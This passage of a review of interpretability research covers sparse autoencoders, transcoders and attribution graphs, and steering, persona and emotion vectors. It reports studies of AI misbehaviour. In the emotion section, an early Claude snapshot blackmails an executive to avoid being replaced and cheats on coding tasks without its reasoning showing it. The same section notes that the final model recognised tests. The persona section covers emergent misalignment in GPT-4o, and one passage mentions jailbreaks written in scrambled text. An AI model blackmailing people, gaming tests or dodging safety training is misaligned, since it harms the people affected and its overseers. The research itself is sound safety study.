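The most detailed public objection came from Marks, who thought DeepMind had tested the wrong thing. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe that uses a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought this could have been true but that the arguments for it were fairly weak. He also pointed out that a plain probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything, so its success should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general as much as their opinion of SAEs.

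One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the change in priorities rested on many results besides this one. He said that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that he would have been happy if SAEs had come close to plain probes. The large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not a single concept in the model.

They also disagreed about what SAEs are for. Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems. He thought more would come from cases where no dataset can separate wanted from unwanted behaviour. For example, a classifier of professions may rely on gender, and a person can read through its SAE features and remove the ones about gender without the gender-labelled examples that a plain probe would need. But someone had since found that deleting gendered words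 also worked well on this task. Marks accepted that this made him less confident the SAE method would work on harder cases, though he still thought the argument was sound. Another participant doubted that cases without such a dataset would arise often if enough effort went into collecting data.

The two sides were closer on what SAEs find. Marks agreed with a description of SAEs as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, similar to clustering, rather than a method for discovering the directions the model truly uses. Later evidence supports this view. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data. Conjecture's team had recovered nearly all the true features in its own synthetic data in 2022, so the recovery rate probably depends a lot on how researchers generate the data.

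*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, compared SAEs trained on language models with random weights to SAEs trained on trained models. In many settings, the two groups got similar scores for reconstruction and for how well an automated system could explain their features. A feature with a clear label may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature would still need to change it inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

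## Transcoders, attribution graphs and the open circuit-tracing library

Changing a feature inside a model can show that the feature affects an answer, but not how. The feature may work through dozens of others in later layers, and that chain is hard to follow with SAEs alone. In 2024 two groups made such chains easier to follow with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation. Anthropic built on this work in 2025 to produce attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another as the model produced a particular output.

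### Imitating a layer

An SAE feature usually affects a later one through many nonlinear feed-forward neurons, so the strength of the connection varies from prompt to prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do.

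A transcoder takes the place of the neurons. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but it reads the feed-forward component's input and tries to predict the component's output y. If ŷ is the prediction and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature strengths, training reduces

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

A transcoder's loss differs from the original SAE loss only in its target. The transcoder learns to predict the component's output from the vector it reads, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct that vector.

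Suppose transcoders have replaced the feed-forward components in every layer. The direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t at the same token is then

influence = (strength of s) × (decoder direction of s · encoder direction of t)

In an invented example with two-number vectors, a "Dallas" feature has strength 5 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.2), and a later "Texas" feature has encoder direction (1, 0.5). The dot product of the two directions is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the Dallas feature's influence on the Texas feature is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The Dallas feature's strength may differ on another prompt, but the 0.7 stays the same because it depends only on the transcoders' weights.

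Researchers can therefore learn something about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate one feature from the first layer of GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

They also checked whether transcoder features are as easy to interpret as SAE features. Without knowing which method each feature came from, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features to be interpretable, a gap too small to show that either method is better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) later found a clearer advantage for transcoders, using a model whose feed-forward outputs really are sums of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary. The transcoder did better on every measure at every sparsity setting,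 even though its task is harder because it isn't given the output it has to reproduce.

The direct linear path in skip transcoders fixes the cases where ordinary transcoders reconstruct worse than SAEs, according to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025).

### Feature circuits in 2024

The first of these feature graphs used SAEs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., March 2024) traced how the small open model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. The team came from Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion, and included one independent researcher. They split each activation into SAE features and the remainder the SAE failed to reconstruct, and made both nodes of the graph. Then they estimated each node's effect with attribution patching, or with a more accurate variant that adds up the gradient at ten points between the original and patched activations.

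Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison makes the features look better than they are, because each remainder is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and found that removing the remainders from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai reached transcoders by a different route. In February 2024, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* traced circuits without patching in a network that plays the board game Othello. The group reported that its code relied on TransformerLens and thanked both Cunningham's group and Anthropic's team for publishing how they trained dictionaries. In May, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation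 Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added transcoders and moved to GPT-2 small. For a given pattern of attention, every connection in the graph was exactly linear, so the method needed only one forward and one backward pass.

Their pruning method drops weak nodes during the backward run, so earlier nodes get no credit for acting through them. They removed the error nodes, on the grounds that nobody could interpret them. On the John and Mary task, their graphs largely agreed with the attention-head circuit that Redwood Research found, but also showed subtle differences depending on which name came first.

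Dunefsky (Yale), Chlenski (Columbia) and Nanda published their paper in June. Their algorithm starts from one feature, finds the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeats the search from each of those. The Fudan paper had appeared only weeks before, so the two groups probably developed their methods independently.

Neither group was the first to suggest transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea to Li and colleagues and to an earlier note by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, and describe it as "proposed, but not explored" in both. So a lab helped originate the idea, and researchers mostly outside the labs showed that it was useful.

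### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described Anthropic's version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They developed it on an 18-layer research model, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" makes a good example, because a model can answer "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas. The procedure has six steps. (The influences in steps 4 and 5 are invented.)

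1. Replace the feed-forward components with transcoders. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.
2. Add error terms. For this prompt only, calculate the difference between each component's true output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a constant. The altered model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
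3. Freeze attention and normalisation. Hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had on this prompt. Every direct connection between features is now linear.
4. Compute the influences. "Texas" gets 3.5 from "Dallas" and 0.5 from an error node, so its strength is 4. At the last token, a "say Austin" feature gets 2.4 from "Texas", 1.2 from "capital" and 0.4 directly from "Dallas", so its strength is also 4.
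5. Prune the graph. Convert the influences on each node into shares that add up to 1, multiply the shares along each path to the output, and add up the paths. "Texas" provides 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" provides 87.5% of the input to "Texas". The total share of "Dallas" is therefore 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.1 = 0.625, and that of the error node is 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075. Keep the most influential nodes and delete the rest.
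6. Test the graph by intervention. Suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model without the error terms on prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident. With their largest dictionary, which had 10 million features, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts.

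Pruning typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten. On a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236. Researchers then labelled the features by hand and grouped similar ones, such as three that each responded to the word "digital" in a different context.

Neuronpedia has a version of the Dallas test for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports that suppressing the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" features made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and activating a "California" feature made it answer "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence for the two-step explanation but not proof. A joint review that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published in August 2025 reports that the model also has shortcuts straight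 from Dallas to Austin. So it probably uses the two-step route and a memorised association at the same time.

Such tests are less demanding than they look because, with attention frozen, suppressing one feature is almost mathematically guaranteed to weaken the features it feeds directly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the effect continues through later features to the output.

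### Why Anthropic made features span layers

When each layer of a model has a separate transcoder, the same concept may appear as a new feature in several layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven features that represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

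The cross-layer reconstruction of layer l's feed-forward output adds up contributions from all the features in layers 1 to l:

ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) · f¹ + W_dec^(2→l) · f² + … + W_dec^(l→l) · fˡ

Training reduces the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty on each feature:

penalty = λ · tanh(c · decoder length · strength)

The tanh function rises at small values and then levels off, so a tanh penalty grows little when an already active feature becomes stronger. It therefore causes less shrinkage than an L1 penalty.

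The extra decoders require a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million. Outside groups can afford the smaller run, but the computation needed increases quickly with the size of the model.

A shorter path may also be wrong. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model does this, the cross-layer graph leaves it out. A graph could also show a two-step answer as a single step, which would mislead anyone using it to study how a model reasons.

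### What Anthropic credits to outside work

Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic for constructing their graphs is "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer transcoders. They name the Dunefsky and Fudan papers as the most similar earlier work. They list four differences in their own method: cross-layer features, a pruning algorithm that considers the whole graph, error nodes and a better visual interface.

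The cross-layer features came from Anthropic's own work on crosscoders. Marks and colleagues had put error nodes in their graphs a year earlier, and Marks had since moved to Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues also thank Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind for advice on implementing JumpReLU.

The evidence that Anthropic adopted the transcoder circuit method is strong, because the company named the published method, explained how it had extended it, and used the result on its own commercial model. But the method came partly from a frontier lab, since Nanda was at Google DeepMind. The evidence that the Fudan paper influenced Anthropic is weak, because Anthropic describes the paper as similar work without saying that it borrowed anything from it. As with SAEs, the outside researchers had developed an idea that Anthropic had already suggested.

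The companion paper was research rather than a safety audit, though one of its case studies examined a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal.

### The open library

Outsiders can view the graphs of Claude that Anthropic has published, but they can't make new ones. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a circuit-tracing library for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a website where anyone can generate a graph from a prompt.

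The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays the graph and lets the user test it by changing features. It initially supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so the release combined Anthropic's method with components trained by a rival lab. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June. By August they had generated more than 7,000.

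Other groups built their own versions. EleutherAI released a library called Attribute. Goodfire wrote a private implementation and used it to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some of the features Goodfire found made sense, such as one that promoted larger numbers when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

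### What the joint review found

The August 2025 review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, has 18 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Lin reports that four teams split the training and testing of eleven transcoder designs, which would have been slow for any one team.

Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they could trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the invented Dallas graph, the error node's share is 0.075, so the score would be 0.925 if everything else led back to the prompt. Real scores can be much lower. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues had reported 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

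Cross-layer transcoders also generally did better than per-layer ones in the review, even with about the same number of parameters, but the gap was not dramatic. Skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations more accurately but did not give better replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the direct path was passing on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders did have a small overall advantage. Google DeepMind recommended them for Gemma Scope 2 four months later, so the best design may depend on the model and the intended use.

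The review also includes a test of a method Karvonen developed for SAEs, a final training stage that penalises changes to the model's predictions. On GPT-2, it reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, so imitating a model's output more closely doesn't necessarily make its computation easier to trace.

Lindsey and colleagues recommended training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs, and pruning the rest. Lab and outside researchers developed both this advice and the tools together, and it's hard to say which group contributed which part.

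### Known failures and outside extensions

The most serious gap in attribution graphs is that they don't show why the model attended to one token and not another, because the method freezes attention to make the calculations linear. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", which doesn't explain how Claude knew that 1945 was correct. They found many cases in which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless".

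The Fudan team, OpenMOSS, later extended the method to attention by training sparse replacements for the attention components as well as transcoders. The resulting graphs show which pairs of features lead a replacement to attend from one token to another. Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia could produce these graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. By then OpenMOSS, which had published work similar to Dunefsky's in 2024, was building on Anthropic's version.

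Zheng Zhao's team at Meta also used the open library, circuit-tracer, for a paper. Hanna and Zhao added support for the TopK transcoders the team had trained for that paper, so other users can load them. This is evidence that Meta found the library useful, but not that Meta used it to check a model before release.

Other groups have adapted the graphs to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that take both images and text, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies them to models of biological cells. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces image generators. Editing one model with features chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects in the images, though edits with features that were merely active together did worse. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*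 (2025) tries to automate the time-consuming work of grouping and labelling features.

Error nodes are another common obstacle. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%. When a user's request for malware was written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why Claude refused. This is a problem for safety work because attempts to get around safety training often use unusual text.

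Transcoders may also misrepresent how a model computes. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, and another found its last digit with lookup features, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that transcoders can "shatter" a structure like this helix into many separate features while still matching the model's answers.

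The fixed connections between transcoder features also don't give a reliable map of the whole model. Many strong connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. The resulting map was easier to interpret, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that it depends on the text used to measure how often features are active together.

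The intervention tests support the graphs only roughly. On 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in both the error-corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. To change an answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original strength, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention worked best. So a successful test is better evidence that a connection exists than of how much the model relies on it.

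## Steering vectors and persona vectors

To test attribution graphs, researchers turned features up or down and checked whether the answer changed. Steering uses the same kind of edit to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, for example away from flattery. Making a steering vector takes only a few pairs of prompts and a subtraction, not a dictionary of features, so small groups with open models could develop the method in 2023.

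### Subtract, scale and add

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as a flattering and an honest answer to the same question.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at one layer.
3. Subtract the second activation in each pair from the first, and average the differences. This average is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model responds to some other prompt, add the vector to its activations at that layer, multiplied by a strength c.

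new activation = old activation + c · v

Here is an invented example with two pairs of prompts and activations of three numbers:

| Pair | Flattering answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about diet | (1.0, 0.4, 2.0) | (0.2, 0.5, 2.0) | (0.8, −0.1, 0) |
| A question about a poem | (1.4, 0.9, −1.0) | (0.2, 0.6, −1.0) | (1.2, 0.3, 0) |
| Average | | | (1.0, 0.1, 0) |

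The last number in each activation depends on the subject of the question, which is the same for both answers in a pair, so the subtraction removes it. The middle number varies for reasons unrelated to flattery, and averaging makes it smaller. Setting c to 2 changes an activation of (0.3, 0.5, 1.0) to (2.3, 0.7, 1.0), which should make the model more flattering. Setting c to −2 changes it to (−1.7, 0.3, 1.0), which should make the model less flattering.

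Unlike activation patching, steering doesn't need a closely matched prompt for each new run. Researchers usually find the best layer and strength by trial and error.

### Four versions from 2023

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and adds the scaled difference at selected token positions of a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

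Steering could also make the writing worse. On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, activation addition cut the toxicity score of the open model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but it raised the text's unnaturalness score from 8.9 to 13.8.

Researchers had already added smiles to faces by shifting the internal values of image models, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for language models by running an optimisation for each one. Turner and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a subtraction. Six of their paper's seven authors were outside the frontier labs, at places such as the University of Bristol and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the seventh, Monte MacDiarmid, was at Anthropic.

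Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), aims to make a model more truthful by editing only some of its attention heads. The team trained a probe on each head to separate true from false statements, ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy, and picked the top K. They then shifted the output of each chosen head:

new output = old output + α · σ · θ

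Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is a strength shared by all heads. If α is 15 and σ is 0.2, the shift along θ is 3. Multiplying by σ gives heads with large and small outputs a comparable push. Turner and colleagues describe this work as independent of theirs, so it is probably a case of parallel discovery. This method needs dozens of examples, while activation addition can work with two prompts.

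*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced a broader, top-down framework that starts with how a model represents a concept such as honesty instead of with neurons or circuits. It distinguished reading these representations to monitor a model from controlling them to change its behavior.

Their reading method, linear artificial tomography, also uses differences between activations. In the version that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) later tested in *AxBench*, the researcher pairs up activations at random, scales each difference to length 1, and finds the line along which the differences vary most. Because the pairs are random, some differences point from dishonest to honest and others point the opposite way. Averaging would cancel them out, but they all lie roughly along the same line. The method doesn't identify which direction along the line is honest, so the researcher still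 has to check.

Contrastive activation addition is closest to the basic recipe. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of prompt pairs where Turner had used one. (Some papers cite the work under the name Rimsky.) Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but the first ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the second ends with the other letter. The researchers recorded the activation at the letter, took the difference within each pair, averaged these differences, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

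Researchers tested steering vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2's chat models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of choosing the "corrigible" answer (accepting correction or change by humans) was 0.57 without steering. It rose to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. A system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised the probability to 0.79 on its own and to 0.93 with the vector added. Steering had little effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which scored 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

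Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU. This version of the method combined work from inside and outside Anthropic. The published version of the paper lists three of its six authors, including Panickssery, at Anthropic, and the others at Harvard, the University of Göttingen and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Most of the questions came from a dataset Anthropic had released.

### Feature steering and Golden Gate Claude

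A steering vector can also be the direction of an SAE feature. Researchers then don't have to write contrasting prompts, but they need a trained SAE and a reliable way to find the right feature in it.

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping features. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?*, the researcher encodes the activation with the SAE, sets one feature to a chosen strength, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. This simplifies to

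new activation = old activation + (chosen strength − current strength) × feature direction

If the chosen strength is 10, a token where the feature activates at 0.5 has 9.5 times the feature's direction added to it, and a token where it activates at 4 has 6 times the direction added. A vector from contrasting prompts usually adds the same amount to every token it is applied to.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts one of Anthropic's examples. Claude normally suggested walking when asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, but it suggested walking across the bridge when a feature for transit infrastructure was set to five times its maximum strength. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge, and Anthropic briefly let the public chat with this version, known as Golden Gate Claude.

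The Claude 3 Sonnet study lists only Anthropic authors and presents feature steering as an extension of earlier steering by other methods. MacDiarmid was one of those authors, so the team had direct knowledge of activation addition. But the steering directions came from Anthropic's own dictionary, so outside steering research probably contributed little to this result beyond the general idea.

### Testing feature steering against social bias

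The Golden Gate demonstration showed that steering could have a striking effect, but not that it was useful. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, varied the strength of each from −20 to 20, and measured the effect on two tests of knowledge and several tests of bias and political opinion.

Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's knowledge for any of the 29 features, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. Within the range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced that share by 47%.

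Other effects were hard to predict. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias increased gender bias in the model's answers by 10% and age bias by 13%. Turning up the anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The team attributed this to having labelled features by the text that activates them, which need not match their effects on the output.

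The most encouraging results came from two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives. Raising either tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and raising the multiple-perspectives feature did not lower accuracy on that test. The team tested only 29 of millions of features, so there may be others like these.

Anthropic did not compare feature steering with vectors built from contrasting prompts. The team listed this as a limitation and noted that such vectors need hand-labelled examples. One member, Meg Tong, had co-written the contrastive activation addition paper, so the team knew the method. In a small preliminary experiment, the effects of writing a better prompt were about as well targeted as those of steering.

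### Persona features at OpenAI

Betley and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) to write insecure code, it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used feature steering to investigate it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, and looked for what had changed inside the model.

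They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

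This method also subtracts averages, but it compares two versions of a model on the same prompts, rather than one model on contrasting prompts. The steering vector itself is a direction from the dictionary.

The strongest of the ten features, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on text by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were about sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The team concluded that GPT-4o had probably learned such characters from its original training text. Training on bad advice then strengthened them, so the model also showed the characters' other behaviour.

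The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed bad examples into the training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the score on the ordinary misalignment test was still 0%. The test did not detect misalignment until bad examples made up about 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

This was an easy case for an audit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that produced it, and compared models that differed only by a short round of training. When they ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. They didn't test whether someone unaware of the problem could have picked out those features.

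All the authors worked at OpenAI. They cite Turner's group for adding a direction to the activations and Cunningham's group for SAEs, and in both cases they also cite Anthropic. They name the published methods and report using them on GPT-4o, which is strong evidence of uptake in research, though outsiders share the credit with a rival lab. They write that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler representation engineering would have.

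Researchers at the University of Bonn then applied OpenAI's approach to four open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by steering a single feature. They also searched one million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports OpenAI's explanation that the personas come from the original training text.

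### Persona vectors and emotion vectors

Researchers can find a direction for a character trait such as evil or sycophancy without a dictionary of features, by contrasting a model's activations. The term "persona vector" for such a direction dates from 2025, but the sycophancy vector for Llama 2 was an earlier example. By 2026, Anthropic's researchers described this kind of comparison as a standard method.

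They used a version of it in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is then

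v = average over that emotion's stories − average across all the emotions

Subtracting the overall average avoids having to choose an opposite for each emotion, which would be difficult for "brooding" or "surprised". The team also removed from each vector the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had little to do with emotion.

The team tested whether the vectors affected behaviour with a scenario in which Claude, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 5% of the typical activation's length raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength reduced it to 0%. The team used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final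 model recognised such tests so often that it never blackmailed anyone, so the results may not apply to the model that Anthropic released.

Steering toward desperation also increased cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Across seven such tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with the vector subtracted to about 70% with it added, at twice the strength used in the main blackmail comparison. In one example, a person reading only the steered model's written reasoning would have seen no sign of desperation.

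As in the bias test, steering had side effects. The calm vector reduced blackmail and cheating but made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. The anger vector increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model instead told the whole company about the affair. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

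In their emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues, all at Anthropic, credit earlier researchers with steering by contrasting prompts, such as "Love" versus "Hate", and write that they apply similar methods. They also cite Panickssery's larger datasets and Zou's brief study of emotions. This is strong evidence that the contrast method reached research on a commercial Claude model. Anthropic staff co-wrote two of the earlier papers, so the method came only partly from outside the company. Anthropic also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in its checks before their release.

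### How well steering works compared with prompting

Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and the Pr(Ai)²R Group, some of whom had built the pyvene library, ran the broadest comparison. For each of four places across two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote 72 examples containing each concept, and the team combined these with 72 that did not contain it. The contrast methods therefore had the same kind of data that Panickssery's team had used.

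The steered model then had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and combined the scores as a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets no credit for mentioning it.

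Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than a plain difference of averages, both at steering and at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The team's new method, which trains a single direction for both steering and detection, came close to prompting and fine-tuning. Google DeepMind cited these steering results when it moved away from basic SAE research.

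Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Panickssery's group had found that steering could add to the effect of a prompt, but they tested traits such as corrigibility, which may be harder to request than a topic. Prompting can't replace steering in an experiment like the blackmail test, because telling Claude to act desperate would show how well it follows instructions, but not whether its existing representation of desperation affects what it does.

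Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, argued that the benchmark had also been unfair to SAEs because many of the features' automatic labels were poor. They instead labelled features by matching them with users' tags on posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. SAEs then performed nearly as well as one of the benchmark's fine-tuning methods, but still worse than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen had discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. Their result therefore shows how well good features can steer, but not how often an SAE will have a good feature for a particular concept.

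Ronge and colleagues, at the Munich School of Philosophy and the California Institute of Technology, repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could find features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Some features activated in unexpected places, and features with similar themes were difficult to tell apart. They concluded that the method often falls short of the reliability that safety-critical uses require, and that researchers should put more effort into predicting and controlling what models output.

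The critics had no access to Claude's internals, so they had to assume that results from Llama were indicative of Claude. Anthropic's SAEs were much larger and may contain cleaner features. But the mismatch between a feature's label and its effect also appeared in Anthropic's bias test, so at least that part of the criticism applies to Claude.

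## Models that describe activations in words

Anthropic's bias test showed that a feature's label does not always match its effect. Other tools skip labelling and turn the activation itself into words. Early versions could produce only single tokens. By 2024, researchers were training language models to answer questions about an activation. Newer models write several short paragraphs about it, and Anthropic has used one of them to audit Claude.

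### Early readings from the middle of a model

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the post *interpreting GPT*, based on something they had noticed while working with GPT-2. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a direction for that token. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the logit lens can make the same comparison with an activation from an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would pick if it stopped there.

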